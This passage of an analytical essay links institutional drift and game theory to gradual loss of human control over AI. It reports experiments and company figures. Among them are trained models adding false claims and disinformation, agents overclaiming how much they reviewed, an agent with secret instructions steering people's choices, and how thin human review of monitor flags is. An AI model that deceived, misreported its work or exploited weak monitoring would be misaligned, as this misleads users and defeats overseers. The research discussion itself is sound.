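Puga and Trefler argue in *International Trade and Institutional Change* that long-distance trade enriched a broad group of Venetian merchants, who used their money to press for limits on the doge and for a parliament. But from 1297, a small group of especially wealthy merchants began to block political competition. This complicates Greif and Laitin's account of Venice as a success, because its government lasted but fewer people could compete for a share of it. A model that tracks only whether an institution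 survives would miss this loss, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, that states and economies will keep running without serving most people.

### Rules that stay the same on paper

Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, studied a loss of this kind in the United States. He argued that American social programmes covered a shrinking share of the risks people faced, as incomes became less stable and more families had only one parent, while most of the programmes' rules stayed in place. He called this policy drift. Many scholars had concluded from the stable rules that the programmes survived the conservative attacks of the 1980s and 1990s.

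Drift can be deliberate. In 1974, Congress passed ERISA, a law on workplace benefits. A clause that almost nobody noticed at the time exempted employers' self-financed health plans from state regulation. Until then, most plans had belonged to insurers who spread the cost of illness across many firms. Companies rushed to set up their own plans, which let them escape regulation and stop sharing risks with other firms. To keep these advantages, they only had to stop Congress from changing the clause.

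A simple game can represent this strategy. In the earlier example of the town that never raises its parking fine, suppose that two parties must consent to any change. One wants the fine to be worth 50 in today's money, and the other wants 20. The fine starts at 50, and prices rise by 3% a year. The second party can block every increase for 31 years, until inflation has reduced the fine's real value to 20. Below that level, both parties prefer an increase. In this game, drift therefore stops at the value preferred by the party blocking reform.

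This game fails the test of generating the change, because inflation comes from outside it. The ERISA case does better, because the exemption drew companies into self-financed plans, which gave more companies a reason to defend it. But evidence for such accounts is hard to gather. *Reassessing Policy Drift* (Waddan, Béland and Rocco, 2015) notes that researchers have to document inaction, which is difficult to see.

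Mahoney and Thelen make a deeper criticism in their 2010 chapter, *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*. They argue that rules are always somewhat ambiguous and are often enforced by people who didn't write them. Slow change happens in the gap between a rule and its interpretation or enforcement. In their view, defining institutions as "behaviors in equilibrium" essentially rules out this gap. This argument is about as close as the political science literature comes to the strong modelling claim.

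They describe four types of change:

- **Displacement** replaces old rules with new ones, sometimes slowly, as when markets gradually take over from state control.
- **Layering** adds new rules beside the old ones. European conservatives, for example, could not abolish public pensions but could add voluntary private ones.
- **Drift** leaves the rules alone while their surroundings change. Japan's ruling party stayed in power partly by not moving parliamentary seats to the growing cities.
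- **Conversion** puts old rules to a new use. France's Auroux laws of 1982 were meant to strengthen trade unions, but employers used them to promote company-level bodies that competed with the unions.

The criticism applies to models that treat an institution and people's equilibrium behaviour as the same thing, but not to every game, because a modeller can write down the rule and treat enforcement as somebody's choice. Suppose a safety rule costs each firm 10 to obey, and the fine for breaking it is 100. If inspectors can visit 100 of 500 firms a year, a firm that breaks the rule expects to lose 20, so it obeys. If the industry grows to 2,000 firms and inspectors still visit only 100, the expected loss falls to 5 and firms stop obeying. The same could happen to a rule that a person must approve an AI system's decisions, if the system makes far more decisions each year and the company hires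 no more reviewers.

A new interpretation of a rule is harder to model than weak enforcement. In *Historical Institutionalism in Rationalist and Sociological Perspective*, Hall (2009) thinks rational-choice models can explain much institutional change, especially when people form coalitions for or against a reform. But sometimes people gradually come to understand a rule differently without any campaign or agreement, and he doubts that a model of coalitions can describe this well.

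The verbal theories also have gaps. Hacker, like Mahoney and Thelen, predicts the type of change from how easily opponents can block reform and how much discretion people have in applying the rules. Mahoney and Thelen adapted their scheme from Hacker's, but the two schemes lead to different predictions in every case.

| Power to block reform | Discretion in applying rules | Hacker | Mahoney and Thelen |
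|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | Low | Drift | Layering |
| **Strong** | High | Conversion | Drift |
| **Weak** | Low | Layering | Displacement |
| **Weak** | High | Formal revision | Conversion |

Much of the disagreement in the second row concerns who can block which changes. Mahoney and Thelen assume that people who can veto a new law can also veto a new use of an old one, which makes conversion difficult. Hacker assumes that officials or employers can change how a policy works even when nobody can pass a new law. To model this as a game, both sides would have to state who has which veto, and researchers could then check this in particular cases.

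### When the players merge, split or contain one another

A game normally has a fixed list of players, but organisations merge and split. Genoa's families merged into alberghi. Greif and Laitin describe the opposite process in Nigeria, which began with three regions. The central government shared out oil money among the states, so smaller and smaller ethnic groups had a reason to demand their own, and by 1996 there were 36 states. *Institutions, Organizations, and Interests* observes that even Greif's later book on institutions gives little explicit attention to organisations.

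A modeller can handle mergers by treating the members of each group as the players. In Genoa, the players would be families who could choose to join an albergo, and a state variable would record which families belonged together. If one clan absorbed two families, its rival would have a reason to absorb two more, so the model could explain why the groups grew. Coalitional game theory, which studies what groups can gain by acting together, has existed since the 1940s.

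A harder problem is that game theory, according to Kulveit's group's work on hierarchical agency, neglects the "vertical" relation between an organization and its members. A standard model treats a coalition as an agreement among members whose goals are already given, but a company also selects its members, trains them and may outlive them all. Principal-agent theory covers some of this relation, since it studies how an owner can design an employee's pay to get the desired work. But it usually takes both parties' goals as given and doesn't explain how a company comes to have goals.

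A game-theoretic model can leave out gradual disempowerment. Suppose a company replaces its staff with AI one department at a time. If the model has a single player called "the company" that maximizes profit, that player stays the same even after the last person leaves. A game can represent an agent-agnostic process because it doesn't specify who fills each position, but for the same reason it can fail to show that people no longer fill any of them.

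The modeller can respond by linking two games, one in which workers and managers bargain inside each company and one in which the companies compete in a market. Each company's choices in the market then depend on who still has influence inside it. Modellers can build such links case by case, but they lack a general theory of when a group behaves like one agent and how it changes its members. The objection therefore identifies a gap in the mathematics but doesn't show that the gap can't be filled.

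### When institutions change what people want

In most games, the players' payoffs are fixed. Greif and Laitin treat some norms and identities as quasi-parameters, which means that past behaviour can change future payoffs. For example, Genoa's clans taught their members to value revenge, and Greif and Laitin suggest that cooperation in Venice encouraged a common identity.

Hall describes a quicker way for preferences to shift. Most people care about several things and decide how much weight to give each. A voter may judge an environmental law as a consumer, a worker, a parent or a citizen, and a campaign that appeals to one of these identities can change the voter's position. A modeller can represent this by making each payoff a weighted sum and letting the weights change during the game.

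Changing payoffs make it harder to decide whether people have lost anything. Suppose people at first value having a say in decisions at 3 and convenience at 1. A generation later, after AI has made most decisions for them, they value a say at 1 and convenience at 3. Trading their say for convenience is a loss of 2 by the first set of values and a gain of 2 by the second. The game can represent this change but doesn't determine which set to use, so anyone who calls the result a failure needs an argument from outside the model.

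The test that no player should want the end state also becomes ambiguous, because people might come to want an outcome they would have rejected at the start. Applying the test to the players' original preferences is more useful. Otherwise, a process that leads people to want their own loss of influence would not count as a gradual failure.

### When people cannot see what they are giving up

In a standard game, the players know every possible move, but real people often can't foresee what a rule will make possible. Mahoney and Thelen cite research by Alan Jacobs on the American pension system. President Franklin Roosevelt had workers pay contributions towards their own pensions, partly so that populist politicians could not expand the scheme recklessly. Decades later, after the populist threat had faded, the same contributions helped protect the pensions from conservatives who wanted to cut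 them.

But people can reach an equilibrium without understanding the whole game. Greif and Laitin rely on a result by the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, in which players who know only their own payoffs learn to predict one another and reach an equilibrium. This works as long as their initial beliefs give some chance to what the others will actually do. Established rules and customs help people know what to expect. But people can't learn this way to expect a move they have never thought of.

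Greif and Laitin give several reasons why people might keep to old habits as conditions change. People may not know about the change or may be paying attention to something else. Even if they notice it, they may follow the old rule because they expect everyone else to. Those who see the problem may also have a reason to keep quiet.

Game theorists have also developed games with unawareness, in which each player has a private and possibly incomplete list of moves. For example, a player may sign a contract without knowing that one clause lets the other side raise the price later. The modeller knows about the clause even though the player doesn't. So these games can represent unawareness after the fact, when a historian knows what people missed. They help much less in advance, because the modeller may have missed the same thing.

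### When almost any outcome is an equilibrium

The last objection is that game-theoretic models allow too many outcomes. According to the folk theorem, if players in a repeated game are patient enough, almost any average payoffs above the players' threat points can be an equilibrium outcome. Tennenholtz's theorem about programs is a similar result for one-shot games.

If the two firms have their original fixed payoffs and next year's profit is worth 80% of this year's, they could keep their reviewers forever, cut them forever or keep them every other year, and each pattern could be an equilibrium. They could not keep them until a date that both know in advance, because cooperation would unravel backwards from that date. But they could keep them until an unpredictable public event, such as a scandal, and then cut them for good, which is an equilibrium if the event has at most a 37.5% chance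 of happening each year. A modeller could therefore make the theory fit a collapse in any year.

Even so, the model rules some things out. If the firms valued next year's profit at less than half of this year's, they could not both keep their reviewers every year in any equilibrium. In a later text, Greif and a co-author defend the rational-choice approach by arguing that it yields refutable predictions about which institutions can prevail in a given situation. To test such predictions, researchers have to measure things like patience and payoffs independently, instead of inferring them from the behaviour they want to explain.

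History can also narrow the possibilities. Greif and Laitin argue that people who face several possible equilibria usually carry on as before, because they expect others to do the same. This favours a pattern of long continuity followed by sudden change, but it still doesn't determine when the change will happen or what will follow.

Greif and Laitin admit that their models will keep a "tautological residue" until somebody tests them on facts not used to build them. They suggest looking at marriage records. If Venice's institutions weakened its clans and Genoa's strengthened them, marriages between clans should have become more common in Venice than in Genoa. They did not run this test in the paper.

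In 2004, Estonia's main political division was between Estonians and Russian-speakers. Greif and Laitin expected this division to weaken as young Russian-speakers learned Estonian to improve their prospects, and thought a class division might replace it. In Nigeria, where the government rewarded ethnic claims, they expected ethnic divisions to last. These forecasts are a stricter test than the medieval cases because Greif and Laitin could not adjust their model to fit the result.

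### What an extended game still explains

The strong modelling claim is easy to refute if it means only that no game can describe a gradual failure. A modeller can take any record of what people did and invent payoffs that reward each person for doing exactly that, which makes the record an equilibrium. Such a game explains nothing, because the modeller could have invented payoffs to fit the opposite record equally well.

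The ERISA exemption shows the difference between representing an event and predicting it. An analyst today could write a game in which employers leave shared insurance plans and then block reform. An analyst in 1974 who understood the clause could have predicted roughly this outcome, because the employers' incentives were clear. One who had not noticed the clause could not have included it, however good the mathematics. A game written in advance cannot include a move that nobody has thought of. The timing of a collapse is a different problem, because a modeller can easily represent the collapse in a game but may be unable to predict when it will happen.

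An extended game explains something if it accounts for facts that the modeller didn't build into it. Greif and Laitin's account of Genoa explains the podestà's odd terms of employment, since an outsider paid only at the end of his term had little to gain by helping one clan take over. It also implies that clans kept arming and recruiting in peacetime, which historians can check. But if researchers choose the quasi-parameter only after they know the outcome, the game mostly restates what they already knew.

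The same standard would apply to a model of failing AI oversight. Researchers would have to name the hidden condition in advance, such as the number of decisions each reviewer has to approve, and estimate the level at which the checks would stop working. They would also need to measure that condition while the checks still appeared to be in place, because people's outward behaviour may not change until the end of this kind of decline.

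## Experiments with competing and delegated AI agents

Slow institutional change is hard to test because the evidence takes years to arrive. Researchers can test incentives much faster by putting AI systems or people into an artificial market or game, changing one condition and measuring what happens. Several recent experiments have tested competition and delegation this way.

### Training models to win an audience

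In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win customers, votes or attention. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each of 1,024 items per task, a model wrote two versions, and twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini with different biographies, chose between them. El and Zou trained the model on the version most of the audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They explicitly told the models to stay truthful, but harmful content still rose, as described below.

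El and Zou then tested each trained model against its untrained original on 1,024 new items per task, and used GPT-4o to check the messages for harmful content. The table gives the results of the second method. A win rate of 50% would mean that training gave no advantage.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | Harmful content, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| **Sales, Qwen** | 50.5% | Misrepresentation 0.9% → 1.3% |
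| **Sales, Llama** | 55.9% | Misrepresentation 2.3% → 2.6% |
| **Elections, Qwen** | 53.0% | Disinformation 5.7% → 7.2%; populism 26.7% → 29.9% |
| **Elections, Llama** | 54.9% | Disinformation 5.1% → 6.4%; populism 23.0% → 25.0% |
| **Social media, Qwen** | 57.5% | Disinformation 1.7% → 4.8%; unsafe encouragement 1.6% → 1.9% |
| **Social media, Llama** | 52.4% | Disinformation 7.8% → 5.5%; unsafe encouragement 1.0% → 1.4% |

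Harmful content rose in nine of the ten comparisons. For example, when pitching a watch case, the trained model claimed it was silicone, which the product description did not mention.

The paper's abstract gives more dramatic figures, such as 188.6% more disinformation alongside a 7.5% gain in engagement. The 188.6% is a relative increase, from 1.7% of Qwen's posts to 4.8%. The abstract's pair of sales figures also combines results from two training methods, and its pair of election figures combines results from two models, so no single trained model produced either pair.

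The gains carried over to real people in the one case El and Zou tested. Participants chose the trained Llama's sales pitch over the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. The result doesn't show that the false claims persuaded them.

The results also suggest that success and deception do not always increase together. With the first training method, Qwen's misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4% while its win rate in sales rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Llama won more users on social media while spreading less disinformation. El and Zou compared the trained models only with the originals, so some of the rise in deception could be a side effect of any further training. Training another copy on versions picked at random would help test this.

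The results also depend on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, misrepresentation and populism still rose by almost a fifth on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

The experiment is good evidence that selection for popularity can make a model less honest without anyone wanting that. It is weaker evidence of a race to the bottom, because each model learned from a choice between its own drafts, not by responding to a rival. Researchers could train two sellers against each other and see whether their deception levels off or keeps rising.

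### Models that read each other's code

The theory of program equilibrium had little practical success at first. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) recounts a 2013 tournament in which programs received one another's source code. The top three finishers ignored the code and played randomly.

Language models are much better at reading programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs that play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. This accuracy is a weaker basis for trust than the proofs that protect FairBot from exploitation,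 because an agent that misjudges about one program in eight will sometimes cooperate with a defector.

In a second experiment, two copies of the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs that played against each other, with the same payoffs as the two firms had in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program received its rival's code and played ten rounds. Both copies then saw the results and the rival's program, and wrote new programs. They did this ten times in each of ten runs.

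The programs analysed their rivals' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. They also became simpler, and many came to resemble tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move. However, the models still responded to each other's programs between matches. Across this game and a second one, a judge model classed only 9.9% of the later strategies as developed independently of the rival's previous program.

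Tennenholtz's players need to read each other's code because they meet only once. Kimi-K2 had a record of past play, and its programs mostly relied on that record instead of the opponent's code. The first match is therefore the closest test of the early theory, and the later matches look more like ordinary repeated games.

Transparency did not guarantee cooperation either. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some models to cooperate without deceiving, some to deceive where it helped, and others only to maximize their own payoff. They used the replicator rule to work out which type would spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a more complicated coin-collecting game on a grid, the payoff maximizers always took over.

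Glass tested nine strategies, each a short document written in plain language instead of code. The strategies took turns as the decider, which could split a sum equally with a recipient or keep all of it. For each decision, Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and applied the decider's strategy. With Glass's payoffs, receiving a share is worth about five times what it costs to give one. The best strategy, Mirror, shares only with recipients that would share with it, and it gave eight shares and received eight. A strategy that always keeps the money received one share and came last. One that always shares came second to last because three of the conditional strategies did not share with it.

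In both experiments, the visible text controls the player. A deployed AI system is different because its behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers set in training, which nobody can yet read like a short program. Duclaux and colleagues point out that other agents may only be able to question such a system and observe its answers, or may know little more than which company made it. A written description of its strategy would help only if the system followed it. These experiments therefore show that language models can play the early theorists' game when researchers set it up for them, but not that the models themselves are transparent.

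### How models respond to incentives

Coherence is easier to test than transparency, because researchers can change the payoffs and see whether behaviour changes in response. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) ran this test in 3,950 games with five commercially available models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

They used the collective-risk dilemma, a game other researchers had designed to study climate policy. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep the units they have left. Otherwise, they all lose those units with probability p. If each player contributes a fair share of 20, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each can expect to keep 40(1 − p), so reaching the target is better for the group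 only when p is above one half.

Four of the five models contributed about a fair share at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed at zero risk, when doing so could only lose them money. When asked separately which choice would pay more, several models answered correctly and changed their answers with the risk, but their contributions barely changed. Telling the models that only their own payoff mattered reduced most of the contributions at zero risk. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing a fair share at high risk.

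A payoff table written in money would predict these models' behaviour badly, though a theorist could still describe them as maximizing something else, such as how equal the split is. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (April 2026) found that models tended to cooperate instead of settling into a Nash equilibrium, though this depended on the prompt and the model. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by contrast, found that models trained to reason at length became free-riders in public goods games.

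Even if models don't respond to incentives, the people who choose between them might. Suppose five players contribute 24 units each and the sixth contributes nothing. The pool reaches the target of 120, and the free rider ends up with 40 units while the others have 16 each. Anyone who picks agents by their earnings within this group will pick the free rider, and a group of its copies will miss the target.

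Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from their games to calculate which models would spread if agents imitated those that earned more. When the population was a single six-player group, the model that contributed least did best, and groups succeeded less often. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, a model that contributed exactly its fair share did best at moderate and high risk. This is probably because free-riders in a larger population share the losses when their groups fail, while fair contributors in other groups keep their savings.

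This result is useful for theories of competitive erosion because cooperation can disappear without any agent changing its behaviour. It also suggests that the outcome depends on whom companies compare themselves with. A company that only wants to beat its closest rivals may choose worse agents than one that compares results across the whole industry.

### When people act through agents

In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) found signs that handing decisions to machines makes people more cooperative, in contrast to the failures described so far. They used the same six-player game with a 90% risk of loss. Some people played directly, some chose one of five simple agents to play for them, and others set an agent's rules themselves. The agents followed fixed rules and were not language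 models.

| Who played | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| **People directly** | 8 of 12 |
| **Agents that people chose** | 13 of 15 |
| **Agents that people configured** | 7 of 8 |
| **Three people and three agents** | 11 of 16 |

They attribute this to the commitment involved in using an agent. People who play directly may see somebody contribute nothing, feel betrayed and stop contributing too. Those who delegate have to choose a plan before they see what others do and can't abandon it halfway, which keeps them from retaliating. In the game of Chicken, by contrast, commitment helps one driver threaten the other.

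The samples are too small to show whether delegation helped. Even with the two kinds of delegation combined, a difference this large in favour of delegation would arise by chance about one time in six if delegation had no effect. In addition, the people who played directly came from an earlier experiment, so the researchers did not assign everyone at random.

The larger study *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) complicates the result. In it, 460 people played in 115 groups of four, with a target of 80 and a 50% risk. People who delegated contributed in more rounds, but in the first game only 42 of the 71 delegating groups reached the target, compared with 37 of the 44 groups that played directly. The gap was clearest when players could contribute 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 units per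 round. In that version, 91% of the groups that played directly succeeded, compared with about half of those that delegated.

Delegating groups often gave too much or fell just short, because nobody could adjust an agent during the game. They also shared the burden less equally. Commitment stopped people from giving up in anger, but it also kept them from making a small correction when the pool was nearly full. Critch's company boards give up a similar power to correct their systems when they drop their check-ins.

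Terrucha and colleagues then had all participants play an unannounced second game, and let those with agents reprogram them. People whose agents had failed raised their contributions substantially more than those whose agents had succeeded. Among groups that played directly, those that had failed tended to contribute less in the second game than those that had succeeded, though only seven had failed. Letting people revise their agents between games may therefore keep some of the benefit of commitment, at least when failure is obvious and the next game starts afresh.

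In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) review experiments in which delegation made people more dishonest, particularly when they could get an agent to cheat without explicitly telling it to. They also report that most participants in the collective-risk experiments said afterwards that they would rather play themselves than delegate.

AI can also influence people who still make their own decisions. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) had 1,283 people play collective-risk games in small groups and gave some of them AI assistants. Assistants that encouraged cooperation raised contributions, but the effect faded after a few rounds. Assistants that offered excuses for selfishness had a larger effect that lasted much longer. If this also holds outside the laboratory, a company that profits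 from selfish advice could harm cooperation more than a well-meaning company could help it.

### Shared resources and chains of agents

In the collective-risk game, nothing the players do changes the rules of later rounds. Games about a shared resource model gradual failure more closely because what players take in one round affects how much is available in the next. Suppose a lake holds 100 fish, and the fish left after each month's catch double in number, up to 100. Fishers can take 50 a month forever. If they take 60, the stock falls to 80 after one month and 40 after two, and they empty the lake in the third.

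GovSim, a 2024 benchmark, puts groups of language models in charge of a shared fishery, pasture or polluted environment. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reports that most of these groups failed to preserve the resource, and that in later experiments stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation. The 2026 paper extends this research to energy use and calculates what a single planner could achieve under the same conditions. This comparison can distinguish a group that failed to coordinate from one that never had enough to share.

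*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an Australian government-funded report by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), explains that one agent's restraint may not help because it leaves more of a shared resource for agents that don't limit their use. The report adds that such resources can last if people monitor use, enforce quotas and increase the penalties for repeated violations. The collapse in these games therefore depends partly on which institutions the players have.

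Delegation between AI systems produces more ordinary failures. In many current products, one model plans a task and passes parts of it to others. *AppSci-Bench* (November 2026) tested a system in which the second agent sees only what the first one writes to it. In 29 of 126 cases with an attached file, the first agent had a detail that the second one needed but did not pass it on. This happened in none of the 166 cases without an attached file. *Lost in Delegation* (November 2026) describes an agent that could not open a web page and did not report this, so the agent in charge kept asking it to try again.

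The strongest of these studies on chains of agents is a controlled experiment in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (September 2026). Six models reviewed sets of documents in five scenarios. The instructions required them to use other agents in 600 runs and to work alone in another 600, with otherwise identical tasks. Delegation led the agents to read more of the material, but when a review was incomplete, the final report was still misleading about how much they had covered.

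None of these three studies tests a delegation cascade, because the researchers decided how long each chain was and when agents had to delegate. To test a cascade, researchers would have to let people choose how much work to hand over, measure whether those people checked less after each handover, and see whether they could take it back.

### From ten rounds to ten years

A game lets researchers change one incentive while holding everything else constant. Huynh and colleagues could run the same game at eleven levels of risk, but nobody can rerun an industry with stronger competition. Experiments are therefore useful for showing that an incentive can cause a particular behaviour, and for finding cases in which it doesn't.

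The fixed rules that make this possible also exclude most of what institutions do. The players can't lobby for a new rule, set up an inspectorate or sue one another. Their colleagues don't retire, and a few dozen rounds don't give skills enough time to fade. Han, Leibo and colleagues list the link between short experiments and long-term change as an unsolved problem.

El and Zou encountered a real institutional constraint when OpenAI's commercial service refused to train GPT-4o-mini for them because the job involved election content. The service had no comparable restriction on sales or social media. A campaign could get around this by training an open model, as El and Zou did in their main experiment. The experiment did not include the years of decisions by companies and regulators that will determine whether such restrictions spread or companies drop them to keep customers. El and Zou also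 acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish a seller who makes things up.

Longer experiments could close part of this gap. Researchers could give competing groups a costly check on their AI agents, let them vote each round on whether to keep it, and replace one member at a time with a newcomer. If groups dropped the check and later members could not agree to restore it, even after seeing the harm, the experiment would have produced a small gradual failure. It would still not show how fast this happens in a company, where the people who drop a check may also decide who gets hired and what the newcomers learn.

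## What is observed at AI companies

AI companies are a useful place to look for these changes because they use AI agents to build their next models, they compete closely, and some publish figures on how much work they have handed over to AI. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), and each company decides what to measure and release.

### How much work AI does

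In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) collected many of these figures for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs that they deceive their developers. They use "handoff" to mean the process in which AI companies delegate research and development to their own AI agents until no person remains involved. They want the US government to set a standard for reporting on it. Apollo could gain from such a standard, since it announced in January that it was forming a team to build products that monitor AI agents (Apollo Research, 2026), but the figures themselves come from the companies.

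Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude had written more than 90% of the code merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025 and above 80% in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The May figure counts only the lines of production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude, and it probably understates Claude's share because the tracing has gaps and other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines. However, these figures measure only the quantity of code. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly exaggerates the gain in productivity.

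Claude also "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Pistillo and colleagues take this figure from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which uses a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, "AI leads", an agent completes most of a task from a general request, while people supervise it, correct its course and approve the result. More than 90% of the work had reached at least the level below, "AI collaborates", where AI does large pieces under close human direction. Anthropic found no kind of research work that Claude did with full autonomy.

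Under these definitions, people still approve the results of work that AI leads. The 26% therefore doesn't show that companies are increasingly handing over high-level decisions such as safety assessments, although the summary of the Handoff report treats it as a sign that they are. The body of the same report describes decision-making as the least advanced part of the handover. Senior staff still decide whether to start a large training run or release a model.

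### How much people check

Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues use these numbers to estimate how much of the agents' activity people review:

1. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand.
2. If 100,000 flags are two in every thousand, there are 50 million transcripts a week. If they are one in every thousand, there are 100 million.
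3. Fifty transcripts out of 50 million is 0.0001%, and 50 out of 100 million is 0.00005%.

People therefore read at most about one transcript in a million, and one in 2,000 of those that the monitors flag. The report's summary gives a looser figure of less than 0.01%, which also covers OpenAI. OpenAI's own reporting implies that its monitors passed between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding sessions to human reviewers.

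The estimate for Anthropic covers only its most-used internal platform. It excludes the automated monitors, which check far more of the activity than people do, and the AI systems that filter and summarise the flags before a person sees them. It also excludes the reading employees do while working with their own agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents write, so they have begun to build tools to keep track of it. Pistillo and colleagues cite the same study's finding that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond. People are evidently still involved in much of this work.

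Oversight can be good even if humans review only a tiny share of transcripts, as long as the earlier stages work well. Suppose agents do something seriously wrong in 100 transcripts a week. If the monitors flag 90 of these, the filters pass on 45 and reviewers recognise the problem in 40, the company catches 40% of the cases even though its staff read very few of all the transcripts. If the monitors flag only 10, even perfect reviewers can't catch more than 10%.

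Nobody outside the companies knows which example is closer to the truth. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not extensively evaluated the summaries or the human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting known flaws in the agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security already uses a similar test, projecting images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays.

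Speed is a separate difficulty. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's misbehaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the agent. A surge of flags could cause much longer delays. At 50 transcripts a week, reviewers would need 100 weeks to review 5,000 flags, though a company could presumably assign more people in an emergency.

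Human control of major decisions can also weaken while people still approve them. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, an AI agent had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. The figure would be more informative if we also knew how often people choose the same options without an agent's advice. Still, it is a reason to test whether reviewers reject deliberately bad proposals, instead of only recording who approved each decision.

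### Why one handover leads to another

Pistillo and colleagues expect the handover to speed up because of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Under this rule, speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. For example, if a research project takes 90 hours of work and ten hours of human review, and AI speeds up only the work, the project will still take at least ten hours.

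| Hours of work | Total with review | Total without review | How much faster without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| **90** | 100 | 90 | 1.1 times |
| **9** | 19 | 9 | 2.1 times |
| **0.9** | 10.9 | 0.9 | 12.1 times |

The review takes ten hours in every row, but the number of projects the company could have finished in that time grows. This is a delegation cascade, because each handover makes the next one harder to refuse, and it would affect even a company without rivals. A company with rivals loses more by refusing if an early lead lasts, and Anthropic has written that such a lead could become durable once models help build their successors.

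Anthropic describes the first steps of this process in *When AI builds itself*. As Claude wrote more code, human code review became a bottleneck, and an automated reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. Besides speed, the company had a good reason to use the reviewer in that it can catch bugs engineers miss. In a test on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the missed bugs that later caused incidents on Anthropic's chatbot site.

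Amdahl's law is not enough to decide whether a company should drop a check. If one project in a hundred contains a flaw that would waste a thousand hours, a ten-hour review that always finds it saves as much time, on average, as it takes. The flaws may also do more damage as agents take on more important work. A company that properly accounted for this damage might keep some human steps however slow they were. Anthropic has said it is considering requiring people to approve certain decisions, but has not said which ones.

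Research at Anthropic seems to be getting faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used internal data and staff interviews for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its main estimate: capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and Mowshowitz notes that this included the analysis of bottlenecks. The cascade argument depends on how much human review slows the company down, and outsiders can't check this without that evidence.

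The figures on review also fit institutional drift. If Anthropic's agents produce twice as many transcripts next year and people still read 50 a week, the share they read will halve without anyone changing a rule or deciding to reduce oversight.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Changes to written safety commitments are easier to trace, because companies publish them and explain their reasons. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its models need before release. Under the new version, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI argued that such a release would raise the danger to the public whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would prevent less harm.

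The framework allows the adjustment only if OpenAI confirms that the risk has really changed, announces the adjustment publicly and judges that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also has to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, which it says is meant to avoid a race to the bottom.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 10 on some scale and a rival releases a dangerous system with safeguards that score 4. The last condition would let OpenAI lower its safeguards to 5, though the condition on overall risk might stop it earlier. If every company adopted the same clause, none of them would lower its safeguards first, but one careless newcomer could lead them all to do so. The clause could also discourage a rival from cutting its safeguards, since the advantage would last only until OpenAI cut its own.

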